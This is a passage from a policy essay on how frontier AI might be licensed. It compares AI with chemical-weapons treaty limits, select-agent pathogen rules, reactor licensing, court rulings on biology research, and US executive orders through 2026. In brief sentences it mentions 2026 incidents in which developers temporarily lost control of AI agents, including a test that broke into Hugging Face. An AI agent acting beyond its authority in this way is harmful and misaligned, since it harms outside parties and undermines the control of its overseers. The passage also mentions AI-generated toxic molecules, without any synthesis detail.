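| Laboratories, for the same three purposes | Less than 100 g a year each | No international declaration or inspection |

The limit on vessel size is useful because inspectors can check it even when the plant is not running. At least 180 days before a new main facility opens, a country must also describe it to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections.

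All of these amounts are dangerous. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground in 1995 with a few kilograms of impure sarin. The limits make it hard to build a military arsenal unnoticed, but they cannot prevent a smaller attack.

The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* also has a general standard, which covers chemicals and amounts outside its lists and numerical limits. Under this standard, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and amount fit that purpose. A gram of sarin meant for murder is therefore illegal, although it is far below the numerical limits. Chlorine is on none of the treaty's lists, because industry uses huge amounts of it to treat water and make plastics, but filling a bomb with it is still forbidden.

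This general ban also covers chemicals that the lists have missed. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. Soviet chemists had developed the Novichok agents decades earlier, but the treaty's members added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019. Under the general ban, states could call the attack a breach before then. This protection may matter more in future, because software can propose more toxic molecules than any list could name. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) had a drug-discovery program search for such molecules, and in under six hours it proposed 40,000, including VX and some that looked deadlier, though the researchers made none of them.

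The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, so each country needs its own law to control companies and individuals. Australia's Act (Australian Government, 2014) sets up permits and national inspectors. Kiribati's law, as published on PacLII, a database of Pacific law, allows a year in prison for making or keeping a Schedule 1 chemical without official consent. The official who decides whether to give consent must follow the treaty's limits.

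By July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile declared by members. Undeclared weapons have been harder to deal with. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has. A numerical limit combined with a general ban defines the offence well, but it cannot make a government obey.

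### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

Licensing has worked best where inspectors had few sites to visit, could count something physical, and knew enough to understand what they saw. Frontier AI meets some of these conditions.

| | Reactors | Pathogens | Schedule 1 chemicals | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places to inspect in the US | About 95 reactors | 230 sites | A handful | Five to ten companies and their data centres |
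| What inspectors can count | Fuel, parts | Vials, people, rooms | Grams, vessel sizes | Chips, electricity, people |
| Can a thief take a copy and leave the original? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Accepted measure of danger | Radiation dose, chance of a meltdown | Effects of known diseases | Toxicity | None for the gravest risks |

Of the three fields, pathogen work is the closest match to AI. A thief who takes a few cells of a bacterium can grow more, and the laboratory's stock looks unchanged. Someone who copies a model's weights also leaves the original in place, and can run the copy anywhere with enough chips. Counting chips would not reveal the theft, so an AI licence would have to control who has access to the weights, as the select agent rules do. The FBI already checks nearly 9,000 people for work with pathogens, so checking the staff who can reach a frontier company's weights looks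 feasible.

Reactor licensing depends on engineers' knowledge of how reactors fail. They can estimate, for example, the chance that a pump and its backup will both break. No one can yet convincingly estimate the chance that developers will lose control of an AI system, so an AI regulator would have to use rougher evidence and would probably argue with companies about it for longer.

Delay would also do more damage in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor runs for decades, so a four-year review takes up a small part of its life. An AI model may be out of date within a year, so even a review that took 18 months, the deadline Trump set for the NRC, would amount to a ban. Regulators could get round this by copying the select agent programme, which registers a site once and then approves changes to its work. In 2024 it approved 960 such changes, or about four per site. For AI, regulators would license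 the company, much as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, and require fresh approval only for its riskiest experiments.

Frontier AI companies could capture their regulator at least as easily as the owner of Davis-Besse could. They are richer than most utilities, know more about their systems than the government does, and can offer its best inspectors much higher salaries.

Legislators could also copy the treaty by pairing a fixed number with a general ban, so that a dangerous system trained just below a compute threshold would still be unlawful. The treaty's ban depends largely on purpose, which works for a chemist who knowingly makes sarin for an attack. But a company could build an AI system that nobody can control while trying to cure cancer, so a general ban for AI would have to depend on what the developer should have foreseen, a kind of question courts decide in negligence cases.

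## Court rulings as a way of governing research, and as a limit on statutes

Judges sometimes decide whether research can go ahead when no legislature has dealt with it directly, as they did in four well-known disputes over biology between 1983 and 2014. The plaintiffs had to sue over issues such as a missing environmental study or the meaning of a word in a statute, and none of the rulings depended on whether the research was dangerous or wrong.

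### The frost experiment

In 1982 Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California, Berkeley, asked the NIH for permission to spray crops with genetically altered bacteria. The natural strain helps frost form on leaves, and they hoped the altered one would displace it. Nobody was known to have released a genetically engineered organism outdoors before. The NIH's 1976 guidelines had banned such releases, but since 1978 its director had been able to make exceptions. His expert advisers split seven to five, with two abstentions, over a plan to use six sites. They then backed a one-site version 19 to 0, and the director gave permission in June 1983.

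Three environmental groups, including Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends, sued that September under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions in advance. In May 1984, a week before the spraying was due to start, a district judge halted the experiment and barred the NIH from approving similar ones. The appeals court upheld the order against the Berkeley experiment but lifted the wider ban. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote in *Foundation on Economic Trends, et al. v. Margaret M. Heckler* (1985) that the NIH had devoted only one sentence to the risk of the bacteria spreading, and had taken it almost word for word from the scientists' application. An adviser had accepted that insects or wind might carry a few bacteria to nearby land, but nobody had considered what the bacteria might do there. The judges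 told the NIH to study the question properly before deciding, but did not find that the experiment was dangerous.

The first authorised release took place in April 1987, when the company Advanced Genetic Sciences sprayed 2,400 strawberry plants with a similar bacterium. The spraying took less than 15 minutes and followed more than four years of protests, lawsuits and delays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests*. The 1984 order explains only part of that delay. County officials had blocked the company's first site, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had fined it for an unauthorised outdoor test. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future*, a state judge refused to stop the spraying the day before it took place, finding "no credible evidence" of harm. A year later, the damage opponents had predicted had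 not appeared.

In 1985, appeals judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that Rifkin's group had ignored the NIH's invitation to comment and gone straight to court. He feared that such tactics would cripple genetic engineering. Opponents would now find these tactics harder to use, because in May 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on environmental reviews.

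The environmental law binds only federal agencies. It affected Berkeley because the university took NIH money and so needed the NIH's approval. The district judge declined to stop the NIH from reviewing experiments that private companies submitted voluntarily. A frontier AI company needs no federal approval to train a model, so opponents have no official decision to challenge. Under a licensing law, every licence would be a federal decision that both the company and its critics could challenge in court.

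### Stem cell funding, stopped and restored

President Obama relaxed the rules on stem cell funding in 2009. James Sherley and Theresa Deisher, two scientists who worked only with adult stem cells, then sued under the Dickey–Wicker amendment, a budget condition that bars funding for research that destroys embryos. They argued that experiments on embryonic stem cells are part of the same research as destroying the embryo that supplied them. The NIH replied that deriving the cells and using them are separate pieces of research.

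| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | District court | Dismisses the suit because the scientists have no standing, a personal stake that entitles them to sue |
| June 2010 | Appeals court | Revives it |
| August 2010 | District court | Stops the funding |
| September 2010 | Appeals court | Lets funding resume during the appeal, 17 days later |
| April 2011 | Appeals court | Overturns the August order, by two votes to one |
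| July 2011 | District court | Rules for the government |
| August 2012 | Appeals court | Upholds that ruling |
| January 2013 | Supreme Court | Declines to hear the case |

Sherley and Deisher were allowed to sue because they competed for grants with scientists who used embryonic cells, Courthouse News reported. On appeal, Ginsburg (2011) wrote for the majority in *Sherley v. Sebelius* that the amendment was ambiguous and that the NIH had probably read it reasonably. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson accused her colleagues of ignoring its plain meaning, according to Stanford Law School's *Stem Cell Injunction Reversed!* (2011).

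According to Justia's summary of *Sherley, et al. v. Sebelius, et al* (2012), the result by then rested on Chevron deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024. If the same dispute arose for the first time today, judges would have to choose the best reading themselves, and the NIH might lose. The order stopped funding for less than three weeks, but laboratories spent more than three years not knowing whether their grants were lawful.

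### Old statutes and new kinds of embryo

Britain's 1990 Act originally defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists later learned to clone animals without fertilisation, by replacing an egg's nucleus with one from a body cell. Bruno Quintavalle of the ProLife Alliance, which opposed cloning, asked the High Court to declare that cloned human embryos fell outside the Act. He expected a win to force Parliament to legislate.

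He won in November 2001. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency law against placing a cloned embryo in a woman, but the law did not cover research. For about two months, until the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in January 2002, a British scientist could in principle have cloned human embryos for research without a licence.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed with the Court of Appeal in 2003. The judges could extend the Act to cloned embryos because its purpose was clear. Parliament had wanted to protect live human embryos, and it mentioned fertilisation because that was how people made them in 1990. Fleischer draws two tests from the judgment, both of which a cloned embryo met. It was indistinguishable from any other embryo except in how scientists had made it, and it could develop into a human being if a doctor placed it in a woman. Parliament removed the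 reference to fertilisation in 2008.

A judge would find it much harder to extend a compute threshold in the same way, because a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations plainly falls below a threshold of 10^25. A definition based on what a system can do would give judges more room to cover new techniques.

In 2011 the European Union's highest court defined "human embryo" for patent law, because the EU directive that forbids patents on industrial or commercial uses of human embryos does not define the term. The case began when Greenpeace challenged a patent held by Oliver Brüstle, a German neuroscientist, on nerve-forming cells made from embryonic stem cells. The court adopted a broad definition that included even an unfertilised egg that could begin the process of developing into a human being. It also ruled out patents on inventions that required destroying embryos first.

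In December 2014, in a case brought by International Stem Cell Corporation, the same court narrowed its definition of an embryo. Scientists can stimulate an unfertilised egg to divide, but it cannot grow into a person. The court held that such an egg counts as an embryo only if it has an inherent capacity to become a human being, so starting to develop is not enough. Neither ruling prohibited experiments, so scientists could continue wherever national law allowed the work, although they had less prospect of making money from it.

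### Why courts act late and narrowly

Courts can act only when somebody sues, so the law the plaintiff sues under determines what the judges can decide. Rifkin worried about ecological disaster, but the statute he used let the judges rule only on whether the NIH had adequately assessed the environmental risks.

Courts can nevertheless act faster than legislatures. The order against the frost experiment came eight months after the suit began, and the Court of Appeal brought cloned embryos back under the 1990 Act six years before Parliament rewrote it. But these are famous cases, and they probably make judges seem to disrupt research more often than they do, because rulings that uphold an agency's decision attract less attention.

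Lawsuits over harm from AI have so far mostly concerned products. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother blamed a chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old in California made a similar claim about ChatGPT. In October 2025, Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* said both cases could soon show whether AI companies have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming people.

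*Garcia* produced only a preliminary answer. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, and a settlement sets no precedent. That left *Raine*, which the family filed in August 2025, as the better chance of a ruling. Congress could also answer the question. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would classify AI systems as products and make developers liable for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care.

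Neither route would do much to govern research, because a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory has not yet injured anyone who could sue. The Hugging Face break-in is an exception, since a test harmed an outside company. But the obvious remedy is compensation for the intrusion, which would not determine which experiments OpenAI may run. The prospect of paying damages may make a developer more careful in the laboratory, within the limits that Shavell described.

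Copyright suits do affect how developers train models, but they do not address safety, and a developer could obey a copyright ruling in full and still build a system it could not control. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could lawfully train models on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims.

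### A criminal ban must be clear

American judges can strike down a statute that breaches the Constitution, but British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. They can interpret it, as they did in Quintavalle, or declare that it conflicts with human rights law and leave Parliament to respond. Litigation is therefore a greater threat to the Sanders–Casar bill than to Sobel's.

An American criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that officials can enforce it as they please. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving a "serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the typical version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it would be, and after nine years of cases they still could not do it consistently. The Court still accepted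 laws that ask a jury to judge whether something a defendant actually did was too risky.

A ban on developing any system that might one day escape human control would be vulnerable under *Johnson*, because a jury would have to imagine what an unfinished model could become. A ban on training with more than 10^25 operations would be much less vulnerable, although lawyers could still argue about which operations count.

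Courts might uphold looser wording if prosecutors had to prove that the developer knew what it was building. The Supreme Court has also tolerated more vagueness in business regulation when a company can ask an official in advance what the law requires. A licensing body could therefore make an imprecise ban easier to obey and to defend in court.

### Code, secrets and free speech

American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech protected by the First Amendment. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government classed it as a weapon and told him to get an export licence. He won in a district court in 1996, and a three-judge appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing rules unlawfully restrained the publication of source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The appeals court then withdrew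 the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any final ruling. *Bernstein* is therefore influential but not binding on other courts.

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, used cases like this to predict how courts would treat two possible laws. One would require developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, and the other would let the government classify AI research as secret. They conclude that Congress could pass both laws, but that the secrecy law would face much stronger constitutional objections. Both work for organisations concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. They acknowledge many of the difficulties.

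They expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with one another, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say that the appeals court in *Bernstein* refused to protect it. *Bernstein* is weak support because the case was about source code and the opinion no longer stands. Some developers also publish weights so that other researchers can study them, which makes weights look more like scientific communication.

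A law is safer from legal challenge if it controls what developers do, such as how many operations they may run on their own chips, rather than what they tell people. A ban on publishing a better training method restricts speech before it happens. Lawyers call this a prior restraint, and judges presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher expect courts to apply that test to secret AI research.

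The government has met a test like this at least once, in 1979, when a federal judge in Wisconsin barred a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Under the Atomic Energy Act such information is "born secret", meaning it is classified as soon as it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. About six months later a newspaper published similar material and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the judge had been right. The case also showed that an order can achieve little once somebody else knows the secret, and a training method can now spread much more widely in a day than a newspaper could in 1979.

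Everyone in the *Progressive* case knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher pointed out in September 2025 that nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The break-ins of 2026 have since shown that developers can temporarily lose control of their agents, but those incidents fell far short of irreparable damage to the nation. Congress would therefore have trouble defending a general ban on publishing AI research.

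Licensing has better prospects. Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive even if a court decides that AI models involve protected speech, provided the law has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. Courts would also apply an easier test if the law ignored the content of a model's output. A compute threshold does this because it applies to every model of a given size.

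A test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon does depend on content, so the government would have to show that the test served a compelling interest and restricted little more than necessary. Mark and Scher think the reasoning in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) would extend to biological weapons. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. But they warn that some judges may find the loss of control over AI too abstract. That would make the bills against superintelligence harder to defend, since loss of control is one of their main concerns.

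Companies would have procedural rights too. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. An AI company with a licence could probably demand a hearing before losing it, except in an emergency. Mark and Scher advise Congress to state exactly when a developer acquires a right to continue and to give licences an end date. They do not address whether the government would owe compensation to a company that spent billions on a model and then could not release it.

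### Why broad delegation has become riskier

Legislators who cannot define dangerous AI research may leave the definition to a regulator. Two recent Supreme Court decisions make that choice riskier. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court rejected an EPA plan to push power companies from coal towards gas and renewable energy. Under the major questions doctrine, it held, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide a question of such economic and political importance. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute.

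Suppose Congress told a regulator to license "dangerous AI research" and let it work out what that meant. If the regulator decided that the phrase covered an engineer's use of a coding agent, a company could sue. Before 2024, judges would have asked whether the regulator's reading was reasonable. Now they would ask whether it was the best reading, and they might also require clearer wording from Congress before letting an agency control such a large industry. The regulator could lose the case years after companies had started to comply. If the statute itself required a licence for training with more than 10^26 operations, judges would have much less to interpret, and it would be clear that Congress had made the decision.

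Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has the power to license frontier models or classify AI research. They also doubt that the Defense Production Act, which exists mainly to secure supplies for national defence, gives a president this power. Congress would have to grant it explicitly, but would not need to list every measure the agency might take.

Even with that power, an agency might be too slow. Mark and Scher write that White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and a final review can take 90 more. Together these steps can take seven to eight months, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Getting permission to collect information from companies can add to the delay. Mark and Scher say this process takes up to 208 days, although the steps they list total 268.

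They want Congress to exempt AI rules from most of these steps. This would save months, but it could make the rules easier to overturn. Judges would still strike down a rule if the agency had ignored an important part of the problem. The NIH lost the frost case because it had almost nothing in writing to show that it had considered the risk. Public comments would help an AI regulator find such gaps before a plaintiff did.

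Congress can still delegate decisions to agencies. *Loper Bright* allows a statute to give an agency discretion expressly, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a broad power for the Federal Communications Commission to raise money for telephone and internet services. The yearly adjustment of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar House bill could survive on the same basis if the statute specified what the official must consider. Congress could further reduce the legal risk by setting the initial threshold itself, limiting how far the official may move it, and restoring the initial threshold if a court strikes down a change.

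## Executive guidance for pathogen research and for frontier AI

An American president can act without new legislation by attaching conditions to federal money, using powers granted by existing statutes, or asking companies to cooperate. For 50 years, the government has relied on grant conditions to control genetic engineering. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so presidents have had to rely mostly on existing statutes and voluntary cooperation.

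### Recombinant DNA and the Cambridge ordinance

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy this recombinant DNA inside bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 a group of leading American researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the most worrying experiments. Scientists at an international meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most of the work could resume with precautions, and the NIH turned those precautions into guidelines in June 1976.

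The NIH guidelines set four levels of laboratory security, from P1, an ordinary bench, to P4, a sealed suite with airlocks. Riskier experiments required a higher level, and some also required weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines forbade six kinds of work, including making genes for potent toxins, releasing altered organisms outdoors and, in most cases, growing more than 10 litres of culture.

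Scientists had to follow the guidelines as a condition of NIH grants, not because of a statute, and NIH (2026) still describes the guidelines as a grant condition. Each university needed a committee to check compliance, and a university or scientist that broke the rules could lose federal money. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad without the approval he needed. NIH took away some of his grants, but it had no power to fine or prosecute him.

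The first precautions were strict because nobody had measured the danger. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to become capable of causing an epidemic. NIH scientists then tested the original fear by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and feeding them to mice, which did not become infected. This was better evidence of safety than the absence of accidents, which might have been due to the precautions.

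The NIH loosened the guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after issuing them. The revision also let the NIH director make exceptions to the prohibitions, and one of those exceptions led to the lawsuit over frost-preventing bacteria. After further changes in 1980 and 1982, most experiments were exempt or needed only local review.

The guidelines did not cover laboratories that took no NIH money, and they gave a laboratory's neighbours little say. Both gaps mattered in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a P3 laboratory. In July 1976 the city council called for a halt to work at P3 and above. The city then asked eight residents, none of them recombinant DNA researchers, to study the risks. After months of hearings, they recommended allowing the research under conditions somewhat stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the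 guidelines binding on all such research in the city, whoever funded it. The ordinance also banned P4 experiments and created a local biohazards committee.

Cambridge added a permit requirement for companies in 1981. The biotechnology company Biogen moved in soon afterwards, and the city became one of the industry's main centres worldwide. Much of that growth was due to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but the binding rules evidently did not drive companies away.

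Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, some of which would have bound private companies across the country. It passed none of them. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and the new evidence was already reducing public alarm. Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily.

The NIH has revised the guidelines many times, but they have stayed in force under nine presidents. According to its *Request for Comment* (2026), the NIH proposed in August 2026 to replace them with a policy that would cover all biohazards, including natural disease-causing organisms, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work. The new policy would still apply only to institutions the NIH supports.

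### Gain-of-function research

Policy on gain-of-function research has been much less stable. The term covers experiments that give an organism new abilities. Such research became controversial in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, to help prevent a pandemic. Critics feared that an altered virus could escape and start one.

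Policies issued in 2012 and September 2014 directed funders and universities to identify research that could be misused. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause affected 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted 10 of them.

The health department ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. Its panel saw only the projects that funding agencies referred to it, and by 2023 it had reviewed just three or four. Outsiders could not tell whether few such projects existed or funders referred too few, because the department kept the panel's membership and reasoning secret.

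The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024 and gave universities a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency issued notices to implement the order within two days of its signing and again in June. The replacement policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

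| Date | Change | Time since the previous change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Obama administration pauses funding | |
| December 2017 | Health department ends the pause and starts case-by-case review | 3 years 2 months |
| May 2024 | Biden administration publishes a broader policy, due to take effect in 2025 | 6 years 4 months |
| May 2025 | Trump suspends funding and orders a replacement | 1 year |
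| July 2026 | Trump administration bans funding for seven kinds of result | 1 year 2 months |

By this count, the government changed its approach four times in the under 12 years after the pause. A scientist whose five-year grant began in 2023 would have had to follow, or prepare for, four different policies by the end of 2026. Britain's 14-day limit did not change over the same period.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that produces, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes, if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from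 mirror images of natural molecules.

A new independent body must review any project that might produce one of these outcomes before the project can receive funding, and should finish within 90 days. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work is covered, and the body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. A scientist or university that breaks the policy can lose current grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

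NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such experiments, welcomes the separate review of uncertain cases because no list can anticipate everything scientists might do (Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*). The policy avoids the main weakness of the select agent list, which is that it does not cover unknown organisms.

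But dropping the list also makes the ban harder to apply. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute. There is already some evidence that it covers too much. About half of the 40 projects that agencies suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Agencies also stopped some antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

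Those projects remain suspended until agencies issue guidance and set up the new reviews. One passage of the policy allows 120 days for the guidance and another allows 180, so the deadline either passed on 17 November 2026 or falls on 16 January 2027. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reported that the policy would take effect in mid-November. It also reported experts' fears that losing carefully regulated research would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

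The government concedes in a footnote that stopping all such research in the United States would require a statute. Institutions with federal life-science funding must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the government only "strongly" encourages institutions without such funding to adopt similar controls. In a 2025 order, Trump asked for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. More than fourteen months later, the new policy left the subject for a working group to explore.

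The policy also exempts most purely computational research. A federally funded scientist may therefore use AI to design a dangerous virus but may not build it.

### From reporting to voluntary review

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used the Defense Production Act to make companies report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, along with their safety tests and how they protected model weights. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. Companies did not need permission to train anything. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The order had lasted less than 15 months, and probably no released model had crossed the 10^26 threshold.

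Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which told agencies to undo actions taken under Biden's order that hindered American leadership in AI. In July 2025 he told agencies to buy only language models that met his standard of ideological neutrality.

In December 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. But a president cannot cancel a state law by order. In *Following Trump Executive Order on AI Congress Must Act*, Frazier (2025) opposed the state laws but was unsure whether the task force would succeed, so he wanted Congress to legislate. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois has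 since passed a frontier AI law.

The administration became more interested in controlling AI in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. The model had found thousands of flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft of the resulting order would have made government vetting mandatory. A later draft gave officials 90 days with each model. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, under which vetting is voluntary and limited to 30 days.

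A developer can ask whether its model crosses the classified threshold set by the National Security Agency (NSA). If it does, the model is covered, and the developer can show it to officials before other trusted partners receive it. The government also helps choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. They get early access so that they can repair their systems before attackers have similar tools. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners. The order also doesn't limit how long the public must wait after the partners get the model.

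Voluntary testing predated the order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a government institute test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements, as The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reported. The order added the NSA's classified threshold and a government role in deciding who gets a model first, but no new money. The Congressional Research Service warned that storing sensitive details about models in federal systems would attract hackers.

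### The interventions of June 2026

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The export restriction affected Americans too, presumably because an online service cannot easily tell which users are foreign.

Section 3(c) of the order did not prevent this. As published in the Federal Register, it says only that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing. Congress gave the Commerce Department separate powers over exports by statute.

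OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 two weeks later. It had planned a general release, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general release. On 8 July, 12 days after the preview, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

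*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a licensing law. The government decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when everyone else can use it. The order doesn't make it an offence to release a model without approval, but a company that has watched officials take a competitor's product off the market has a strong reason to ask first. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also calls the June interventions a de facto licensing scheme.

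The administration describes the arrangement as collaboration. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order will strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. In the order, Trump says he refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

"De facto licensing" fairly describes what happened in June, though two cases do not show that every release now needs approval. Both restrictions ended within weeks. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The framework for voluntary review might show how far the government's control extends, but according to the think tank, officials finalised it in August without publishing it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes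 AI framework, official says* likewise attributed the news that it was finalised to an official.

An unpublished framework makes favouritism harder for outsiders to detect. Before the Mythos preview, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that letting the government help choose early users could allow it to punish companies it disliked. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access before an election and refusing the other. Neither offers evidence that such favouritism has happened.

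### What a developer lacks without a statute

Reactor licensing has many faults, but an applicant can find out what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires and challenge its decision. A developer that submits a model for voluntary review has much less protection.

| | Reactor licence | Review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published regulations | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
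| Deadline | 18 months for a new reactor, under Trump's 2025 order | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model; none for public release |
| Reasons | Published safety evaluation | The order requires none |
| Appeal | Administrative hearing, then a federal court | The order creates no right to one |

Section 5(c) says the order creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Most executive orders contain a clause like this, and it does not stop a developer from suing under the Constitution or another law. But Congress has exempted most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people normally use to challenge a federal agency.

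An informal request is also difficult to fight in court. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not coerce private companies to suppress speech the officials dislike. OpenAI would have had to show that the government's request was coercive and that releasing GPT-5.6 was a form of speech. It would also have had to sue officials whose cooperation it needed, over a delay that lasted 12 days.

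Some developers would prefer a statute. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI called for a binding national framework with mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder noted that this would also suit OpenAI's business, since large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a clearly defined procedure for restricting a model that poses substantial risks. The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict such a model, provided that officials disclosed the decision and courts could review it. It also suggests letting Congress override the president. The FRONTIER Act would create a statutory power to suspend models.

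### The September accord and after

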